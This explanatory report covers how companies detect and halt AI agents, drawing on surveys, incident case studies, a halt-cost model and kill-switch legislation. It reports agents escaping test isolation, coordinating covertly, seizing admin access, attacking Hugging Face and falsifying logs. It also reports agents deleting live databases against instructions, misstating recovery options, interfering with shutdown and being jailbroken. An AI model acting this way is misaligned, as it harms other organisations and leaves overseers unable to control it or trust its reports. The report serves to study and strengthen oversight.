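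An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 80 of 100 companies in a well-funded sector have engaged boards, compared with 20 of 100 in a poorer sector. In the first sector 65% of companies have a certain control, and in the second 20% do, regardless of whether their boards are engaged. Across both sectors, 56 of the 100 companies with engaged boards have the control (52 + 4), compared with 29 of the 100 others (13 + 16). This 27-point gap is about the size that Kiteworks reports, although no board in the example has any influence on whether its company has the control.

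The word "strongest" is doubtful too. Kiteworks reports that companies with engaged boards lead by 26 to 28 points, but companies with good audit trails lead by 20 to 32 points, and companies affected by the EU AI Act by 22 to 33. The three groups surely overlap. A company that expects to fall under the Act may start keeping better logs and brief its directors because of it, and a simple comparison cannot separate the effects.

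The 2026 survey is even less suitable for testing the claim, because Kiteworks includes regular board reporting in both of its maturity scores, as one of 11 controls in the first and one of 19 in the second. A company that adds AI to the board's standing agenda therefore gains about nine points out of 100 on the first score and five on the second without changing anything about its AI systems.

A better study would follow the same companies for several years. Some boards will take up AI for reasons unrelated to their company's controls, such as the arrival of a new chair. If outsiders measure the controls and find that they improve faster at those companies than at similar companies whose boards did not change, boards would deserve some of the credit. Boards already have good reasons to pay attention to AI, but without such evidence they should not assume that their attention will improve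 controls by 26 points.

### What the surveys support

In each of these surveys, at most half of respondents said they could halt an agent, or cut off its access, within an hour. Okta, Cequence Security and ISACA put the share claiming a quick response at between a quarter and a third, although they asked different people about different abilities. That agreement is reasonable evidence that a company whose tests show it can stop an agent within a few minutes is well ahead of most others.

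It would be fairer to say that most companies have not shown they can stop their AI than to make the common claim that they cannot, which the surveys do not support. Only the two Kiteworks surveys come close to supporting that claim, and the larger one measures whether companies have a documented capability.

The survey figures also don't show which safeguard a company should build first, since all of them are weak. Fewer than half of security executives can find all their agents, a third of companies apply least privilege, and about one in eight respondents report regularly testing their ability to halt a system. The figures do give some support for setting limits in advance, because many companies need hours to respond and may take a year to cut that to minutes.

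### What measured times would add

Researchers could replace most of this guesswork by timing stops at companies chosen at random. An outside tester would pick one agent at each company and measure the time from the start of a drill to the agent's last action. With 100 companies, the estimated share that can stop an agent within, say, 15 minutes would be accurate to about ten percentage points either way. Exact times would also be more informative than "within hours", which could mean two hours or twenty.

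Companies can refuse to take part in voluntary drills, and those with poor controls have the most reason to. Suppose researchers invite 400 companies, 100 agree, and 60 of those stop their agent within 15 minutes. The true share of the 400 that could do so might be anywhere from 15%, if every company that refused would have failed, to 90%, if they all would have passed. Voluntary drills would therefore leave almost as much doubt as the surveys do. A regulator or an insurer could require participation. European financial supervisors are probably best placed to start, because DORA already requires firms to test their important systems every year.

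The tester should also ask somebody at each company beforehand how long the stop will take, to check how well survey answers predict actual results. In ISACA's poll, 32% predicted less than an hour. If 60% of those companies managed it, they would make up about 19% of the total. If 40% of the companies that answered "do not know" also managed it, they would add about 22 points, bringing the total to about 42%.

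## What incidents and tests show about detecting and stopping AI systems

Six cases from 2025 and 2026 can be compared by who noticed the problem, how long that took, what halted the activity, and what was missing. Unlike surveys, which record what people believe about their controls, incidents provide dates for what happened.

In at least three of the six cases, developers or testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Those cases are good evidence of how people detect and halt a misbehaving system, but they do not give failure rates for ordinary business use. Two others, at Replit and PocketOS, happened while people were using commercial products for everyday work.

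### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents, without the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored.

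The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises a longer report by Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
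| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts network access; the last recorded action is at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face and begins containment |
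| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had missed |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs |

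Hugging Face therefore halted the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI made the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in early August, but dates the first contact between the companies to 16 July.

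### What Hugging Face could see

11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face announced the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Staff therefore probably recognised the intrusion on Monday, up to two and a half days after it began. Several of the company's security tools had raised alerts before then. According to noze, nobody had connected the alerts or raised their priority, so they did not show that an attack was under way.

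Investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, including 7,677 from the Saturday. The Saturday actions averaged one every 11 seconds, or about 320 in the hour it might take to assemble a response team at a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Cutting network access worked, but it was only partly responsible for the drop in the agents' activity. The number of actions had already halved on the Sunday. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early that day, and they do not know why. If the runs had continued, Hugging Face would have faced a faster attacker on Monday.

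The agents had also obtained what they were looking for before they were halted. They reached five customer datasets that seem to relate to the exercises, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories. A faster halt could have prevented some of this, but only if somebody had first understood the alerts.

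During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attacker's log, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should test its chosen model on a sample attack log beforehand.

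### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and instances of prohibited internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

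The activity continued until it overloaded the shared service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been coordinating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

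OpenAI had therefore detected the problem and shown that it could halt the activity. But it had no rule requiring anyone to stop the run on 27 June, and no condition that had to be met before restarting on 7 July. Stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible belonged to later runs. Keeping the tests off until someone could explain the agents' messages would have had a much better chance of preventing it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

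Among the six cases, this sequence best supports settling authority first. It also bears on how much a board should see. The on-call staff had the important facts in June, but the leaders above them did not appreciate their significance in July. A live feed for directors would have given the same data to more people who could misread it. A rule requiring staff to report certain findings, such as agents communicating when they should be isolated, to a named executive would have cost less and probably helped more.

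Fully stopping an AI system can take many steps, as the containment after 20 July shows. In the first hours, responders ended six programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI blocked the test from running and initially denied outside network access to every workload in that research environment. It still took until 29 July to find the last version of the model. An accurate register of running models might have shortened those nine days, though OpenAI says that version carried little traffic, so it may have done no harm.

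Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's response was outside their scope, so the account of who knew what in June and July comes from OpenAI alone, though it is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on the company.

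In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record. The changes were small, but they matter to any company that relies on an agent's own log, because an investigator with only those transcripts could not have trusted every line.

### The Medicare portal

A second case involving OpenAI concerns access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

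Even on the shortest reading of those dates, OpenAI took a month to find out and another ten days to tell the government. The whole interval was at least ten weeks. NIS2 allows organisations in the EU one day, rather than ten, to give an early warning.

The dates do not show how long the access lasted or what ended it, so the case reveals little about how well anyone could have halted the agent. It does show that an off switch is useless if nobody knows there is something to stop. By August, OpenAI could only investigate and inform the people affected. The case therefore supports the argument for starting with a live record, provided someone examines it within hours.

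It also shows that a company can have a good procedure for informing its own executives and still leave the owner of the other system waiting to be told. The manufacturer's list of urgent events, which includes an AI system breaking into another organisation, should therefore name the person who contacts that organisation and set a deadline for the call.

### Anthropic's search of old tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs to check whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, across three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

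The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither of those two had noticed anything.

No one halted these runs to protect the victims. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the library's automatic security checks removed it. In another, the model concluded that its target was real and ended its attack, but when Anthropic (2026) later reran the model from various points in the same task, it carried on in most attempts.

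Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough that someone checking once every working shift could have caught most of them in progress. Anthropic had the transcripts throughout, but for most tests it reviewed only a sample, and only afterwards.

Searching the records later was also difficult. The July review missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan reduced these to 9.2 million for a model to review, and that review found no other cases as serious. This suggests that a company should be cautious about concluding, after a week of investigation, that it has found every incident.

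Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that their environment was simulated, a claim that appeared repeatedly in their written reasoning. By September it thought this reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, despite strong evidence that the systems were real. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the case of the harmful package because they were misled by the same reasoning. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

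Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company has since added a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before the host program carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. This small automatic kill switch depends on the live record and on limits fixed beforehand. All three were missing or weak in these tests, so debating which to build first would not have helped Anthropic much.

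### A stop within an hour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, responded faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

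On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

Of the six cases, the off switch worked best in this case, but the stop still came about three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise in real time, so it relied on general security tools to detect a side effect. It has since begun introducing live monitoring that can block an action.

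AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider that access as models improved. A list of permitted connections would have prevented most of what happened, however fast the response. The case therefore supports both the tested switch and limits set in advance, but it supports the limits more strongly.

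Agents in this exercise also reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Similarly, at OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material left over from the earlier activity. Ending a program may therefore not be enough. Before a restart, somebody has to look for accounts, credentials and files the agent created, because the next agent may find them.

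### Why the counts are not failure rates

These reports are a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems go wrong. Ten of AISI's 122 runs went wrong, or about one in 12, compared with six of 141,006 in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, although one of the models appears in both.

Most of that difference comes from the tests. AISI counted runs of one difficult exercise with the internet open. In some of those runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, including a great many in which nothing unusual happened. Neither set of runs resembles routine company work, such as a year of invoice payments.

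The models in these tests were also told to attack something. The manufacturer's payments agent has no such instructions, and it runs with its supplier's safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents, and that the checks in its programming product would have blocked two of them. Anthropic made these estimates about its own products after the incidents, so they deserve some caution.

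Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days show the risk is real but do not establish an industry pattern. The response times apply to business use better than the rates do, because a company's staff have to notice an alert and decide how to respond regardless of what the agent was doing.

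### Two databases lost in ordinary use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, described on X how an AI agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building. He was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions, and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

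Lemkin noticed the loss himself, after the deletion was complete. The agent's messages indicated that a restore was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases.

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 he wrote that Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent had been working on a routine problem in a test environment, but it used a credential with far wider powers than the task needed. The same command destroyed the backups, which the hosting company, Railway, kept in the same place as the data. Railway later recovered the data.

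Both accounts come from customers with a reason to blame their suppliers, and neither has had an independent investigation like the one at OpenAI. But the suppliers did not dispute the central fact, that an agent deleted live data within its technical permissions.

A kill switch could not have acted in time in either case. AISI needed an hour, which is 400 times as long as the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. Even a person watching the screen, ready to stop the system, would have had to recognise the command as a mistake before it finished. The formula for losses that accumulate by the hour does not apply, because the first wrong action did all the damage.

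Withholding permission to delete a live database would have prevented both losses. Backups that the agent's credentials could not reach would have limited the deletion to a temporary interruption. The hosting company can also hold every deletion for, say, 48 hours before it becomes final, so that someone has time to notice and cancel it. According to Railway's chief executive, other ways of deleting data on its service already had such a delay, and Railway added one to the command the agent had used.

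Replit's case also shows why a company should not ask a faulty agent how bad the damage is. If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that the database could not be restored, he might have rebuilt it by hand unnecessarily. Under the instructions for a full stop, staff should check the damage in the storage system or with the bank.

### Controls the system cannot change

In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but these tests do not measure how often this happens in deployment. A company can plan for such interference without knowing its frequency, because the same precaution also covers agents that an attacker has taken over or whose programmers made a mistake.

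Any means of stopping an AI system must rely on controls the system cannot change, such as the bank's power to suspend a key or a firewall on which the agent has no account. Lemkin's instruction to leave the database alone was not such a control.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI relied partly on a shared software service to keep its agents off the internet, and the agents gained control of that service. The recorded activity ended after Hugging Face cut off network access.

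For the payments agent, the company can check this by listing every control that could halt the agent, then every account that could switch off or reverse each control. A control does not count if one of those accounts is the agent's own, or if the agent could read a stored credential for one of them. The agent at PocketOS used a credential that nobody had meant for its task. The people who halt the agent should log in through accounts whose credentials never pass through the agent's machine.

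Independent controls cost money and need upkeep, so a company with dozens of harmless text tools does not need to build them for each one. The expense makes sense for the few systems that can move money, delete records or reach other organisations.

### The cases compared

The table treats OpenAI and Hugging Face separately, because they noticed at different times and had different means of stopping the agents.

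| Case | Who noticed, and after how long | What halted the activity | What was missing | Could a kill switch have acted in time? | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Its own staff, within about two and a half days | Cutting network access, after many runs had already ended | Alerts that somebody connected and acted on at a weekend | Yes for part of the theft | A live record, then a switch |
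| OpenAI, same incident | On-call staff on 27 June; the link to Hugging Face only on 20 July | Blocking the tests and the agents' network access | A duty to stop, and conditions for restart | Yes, with two weeks to spare | Clear authority |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, at least a month later | Not established | Timely detection and notice | Not once OpenAI knew, in August | A live record |
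| Anthropic's tests, January to July 2026 | Anthropic, months later | In one case an outside library's checks; in another the model itself | Live monitoring and a sealed test environment | Yes, if anyone had been watching | A live record and limits |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Its security team, after about three days | Ending all runs within an hour of the alert | Live monitoring and limits on internet access | Only for the last of the activity | A tested switch and limits |
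| Replit, July 2025 | The customer, after the deletion | The deletion was already complete | Separation of live data | No | Limits |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The customer, after the deletion | The deletion was already complete | Narrow permissions and separate backups | No | Limits |

No view does best on every incident in the table, and the incidents are not a representative sample. They became public because they were serious or because the organisation chose to disclose them, so the table can show how controls fail but not how often they succeed. Perez's much larger collection of incidents has the same weakness.

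The rows differ most clearly in how long the harm took. At Replit and PocketOS, a single command was enough, so only a limit on what the agent could do would have helped. The tests at Anthropic and AISI and the intrusion at Hugging Face went on for many hours or days, so people had time to intervene if they had noticed and been willing to act. The Knight Capital incident, at 45 minutes, falls in between. After the Hugging Face breach, some American banks prepared for both fast and slow incidents by narrowing their agents' access and reviewing their kill switches.

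A company can sort its own agents' tools in the same way, by asking how much damage one call to each tool could do before anyone could react. If a single call could do more damage than the company could bear, as with deleting a ledger or changing a supplier's bank details, the company should either withhold the tool or require a person's approval or a delay before the action takes effect. If the damage would build up slowly, as with ordinary payments to established suppliers, the company can reasonably rely on a live record of the agent's actions and a shutdown procedure that staff have practised. The manufacturer's payments agent has only four tools, so its staff could sort them in an afternoon.

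## What a stop costs and who holds the switch for a rented model

Nobody depended on the work of the agents in the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, so stopping them wasted little beyond research time. A company that relies on an AI system for daily work has more to lose, because halting the system can itself do harm. Staff may hesitate to order a stop if nobody has worked out beforehand how much harm it would do.

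### The harm a stop can do

Halting an AI system can leave a transaction half done. An agent that takes orders may have charged a customer's card but not yet sent the order to the warehouse. Halting a system can also remove a protection. A bank that switches off its fraud-screening system has to either let payments through unchecked or make honest customers wait.

Other harm builds up over days. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical accountancy practice whose agent adds new clients to the billing system, runs compliance checks and sends out terms. The practice might tolerate a few days without the agent, but weeks or months could be disastrous. A company may also owe its customers a certain level of service, and rules for critical sectors often require it to keep operating through foreseeable failures. Mondaq argues that the sudden loss of an AI model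 is now foreseeable, so a regulator could penalise a company whose plans ignore it.

Staff may not be able to take the work back. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to check and pay one invoice. The manufacturer's agent pays 40 an hour, day and night, so replacing it would take four clerks at all times, or about 17 full-time employees. Two clerks working eight-hour days would pay only 160 of each day's 960 invoices, so somebody would have to choose the most urgent sixth. The clerks who matched invoices before the agent was installed may also have left, and their successors may never have logged in to the bank's website.

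Some American banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, according to one unnamed source in the Hindustan Times report. A loan application can usually wait a few days, but a fraud check is of little use once the money has gone. Smaller companies may be more exposed than banks. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, whose company Keeper Security sells password-management software, says smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few frontier models, while large companies can afford a wider range.

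### Comparing an hour's running with an hour's halt

A company can decide in advance when halting is worth its cost. It needs three estimates for each system: the harm of an hour's running when the system is sound (*S*), the harm of an hour's running when it is faulty (*F*), and the harm of an hour's halt (*H*). If *p* is the chance that the system is faulty, then

expected harm of running = *p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *S*.

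Halting is better when this exceeds *H*. As long as *F* is greater than *S*, that happens when

*p* > (*H* − *S*) / (*F* − *S*).

A hypothetical bank's fraud-screening system checks 10,000 transfers an hour. Of these, 20 are fraudulent, worth $1,000 each. The system stops 18, so $2,000 gets through. It also blocks 50 honest transfers, at a cost of $20 each in staff time and compensation. A normal hour therefore costs the bank $3,000.

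One morning an alert shows unusual data leaving the system. It could be a harmless backup, or an attacker could be copying customers' records. If it is an attacker, the bank will lose 1,000 records an hour and spend $40 on each affected customer, which raises the cost of keeping the system running to $43,000. The bank can't block the system's outside connection and keep the system running, because the system reaches its rented model through that connection.

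The bank could halt the system in three ways. It could fall back on an older set of fixed rules, which would stop 12 of the 20 frauds, block 200 honest transfers, and cost $12,000 an hour in total. It could let every transfer through, which would cost $20,000 in fraud. Or it could hold all 10,000 transfers, which would cost an average of $3 each.

| Choice | Hourly cost if the system is sound | Hourly cost if it is faulty | Expected cost at a 30% chance of a fault | Better than running when the chance of a fault exceeds |
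|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $3,000 | $43,000 | $15,000 | |
| Use the older rules | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 23% |
| Let transfers through unchecked | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 43% |
| Hold all transfers | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 68% |

If there is a 30% chance of a fault, a bank with working older rules should switch to them, but a bank that has retired those rules would do better to keep the system running while it investigates. So having a fallback affects whether the bank should stop the system, as well as how disruptive the halt will be.

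These costs change as a halt goes on. If fraudsters notice the weaker screening and double their attempts, the older rules will cost $20,000 an hour and the threshold will rise to 43%. Customers whose transfers the bank holds may miss a rent payment by evening. Somebody should therefore repeat the comparison every hour or so, using what the investigation has found.

An average can also obscure a rare but very large loss. Suppose a real leak has one chance in a hundred each hour of exposing something worth $5 million. That adds $50,000 to the hourly cost of running a faulty system, and the threshold for switching to the older rules falls to 10%. Some options may also be unlawful, whatever they cost. If the law requires the bank to screen transfers, the bank has to rule out the option in the third row.

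Most of these numbers will be rough guesses. The ranking is still useful if it stays the same when staff halve or double each guess. If changing a guess alters the ranking, staff know which figure to check first. The company can then write the result as a plain instruction for the person on duty, as the manufacturer did in its one-page delegation.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The bank decides whether to halt its own system, and it can normally stop that system from using the rented model by cutting its link to the model. Only the supplier can halt the model itself. The supplier can do so even if the bank wants to keep using it, and a government can order the supplier to halt it.

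On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them.

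The government learned of the Amazon report and sent Anthropic an order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as requiring the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours the company disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

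The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. In its own later tests of other models, it found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could write the same exploit. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives an argument for the government's side. Anthropic had judged the version without strict safeguards too risky for the public, so if people could easily get around Fable's safeguards, Fable could pose a similar risk.

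Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which can impose an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had enforced export controls to cut off access to an AI model before, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that no rules set out how anyone could switch off such a model. So Perez's questions about who may order a stop, and on what evidence, had no settled answer here either.

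On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which included over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

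Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A company whose programming agent worked well on 12 June therefore had reason to test it again in July. Customers who rented Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had a promise that it would be restored as quickly as possible, but no firm date.

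If the manufacturer's payments agent had used only Fable 5, 18,240 invoices worth $45.6 million would have come due during those 19 days. The easiest remedy would have been to switch to an older Anthropic model. Mondaq advises companies to consider older models anyway, because they are often good enough, cost less, and are less likely to worry a government.

### What the supplier's terms promise

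Contracts offer customers little protection against a withdrawal like this. Anthropic's standard terms, as Mondaq quotes them, let the company suspend any part of its service if the law prohibits it or if providing it would cost materially more. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost data and profits. Mondaq considers these terms typical, since most AI and technology contracts do not guarantee constant availability and let the provider suspend a service that has become unlawful.

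A company could ask its supplier to say as soon as possible which models an order affects and which remain available. That would be more useful than a notice period, which would not have helped in June because Anthropic itself had no notice.

Suppliers' log policies mainly serve the suppliers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, but this does not guarantee that customers can obtain those records. Thirty days is also well short of the six months for which the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control. The manufacturer should keep its traces in its own store so that it can still reach them if its account is suspended. It also has to accept that the supplier may keep copies of its invoices for a month.

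Mondaq suggests negotiating compensation for suspensions, which may work in a large outsourcing contract but rarely for a cheap standard service. It also advises companies not to promise customers more than suppliers have promised the company. Some cyber insurance covers business lost when computer systems fail, but a buyer should ask whether the policy counts a lawful government order as a failure.

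The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies may need a way to check the nationality of the people who use their AI. Such a check would not have kept anyone's access open in June, but it could matter if a later order let suppliers keep serving customers that have one.

### What a second model solves

A company can set up its host program to switch to a second supplier's model when the first becomes unavailable. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor whom the host program can replace with an understudy so that the play goes on.

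The benefit depends on how often the two models fail together. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or just under an hour a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from events that take down both, they will be down together for at least 44 hours a year.

A single government can be such a shared cause. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request concerned a new model, so it is weaker evidence than a withdrawal would be, but a company that planned to switch to GPT-5.6 might have had to wait. A company can avoid some of this dependence by renting from a supplier in another country, or by downloading a model and running it on its own machines, though it then has to secure and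 halt the downloaded model without a supplier's help. Mondaq points out that even when a rented model runs in a data centre at home, a foreign supplier can still connect to that centre and shut the service down.

A second model also doesn't fix faults elsewhere. If the supplier list contains a fraudster's bank account, both models may pay it. The two models will probably make different mistakes, so the company should regularly run the second one on past invoices and require approval for its first live payments.

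Automatic switching also makes the agent harder to stop. If a duty analyst cuts the link to the first model, the agent may still be paying suppliers a second later, using the second model. Nguyen concludes that people have to shut down the host program, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success against a rogue agent whose host program could be anywhere. The manufacturer has a much easier task because it knows where its host program runs and which key releases the money. Its instructions for a full stop should include disabling the automatic switch to the second model.

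### Proposals for a legal switch

The June order and the attack on Hugging Face prompted several proposals in the United States, and an MP made one in Britain. The proposals would bind different parties.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Effect on a company that rents a model | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the largest commercial models | Notice where possible; perhaps a move to a backup or an earlier model | In a House committee on 26 November |
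| AI Emergency Button bills | Developers of advanced models, in the Senate version | No direct duty | Senate blocked fast-tracking on 16 September; a House bill followed on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST, which would write guidelines | Guidance on tracking and controlling its agents | Introduced on 15 September |
| California's executive order | A panel of experts | None yet | Issued on 18 September |
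| UK amendment | The operator of an AI system or data centre that ministers order shut | Could lose the model; could receive an order if it hosts its own | Proposal by an MP |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed proposal. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to restrict users, disable single capabilities, reduce a model's computing power or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take such steps, in proportion to the danger, after incidents such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but the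 order would stand in the meantime. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill would probably not have applied to either event that prompted it. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test with an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The June event was a bypass found by researchers, which is not among the triggers Anadolu lists. The government could therefore still choose an export control letter, which gives the supplier fewer safeguards.

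Congressman Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, argues that AI now acts as well as answers questions, so the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down a dangerous model. Anthropic partly agrees. While complying with the June order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* lists several AI safety groups that back the bill, including the Alliance for Secure AI.

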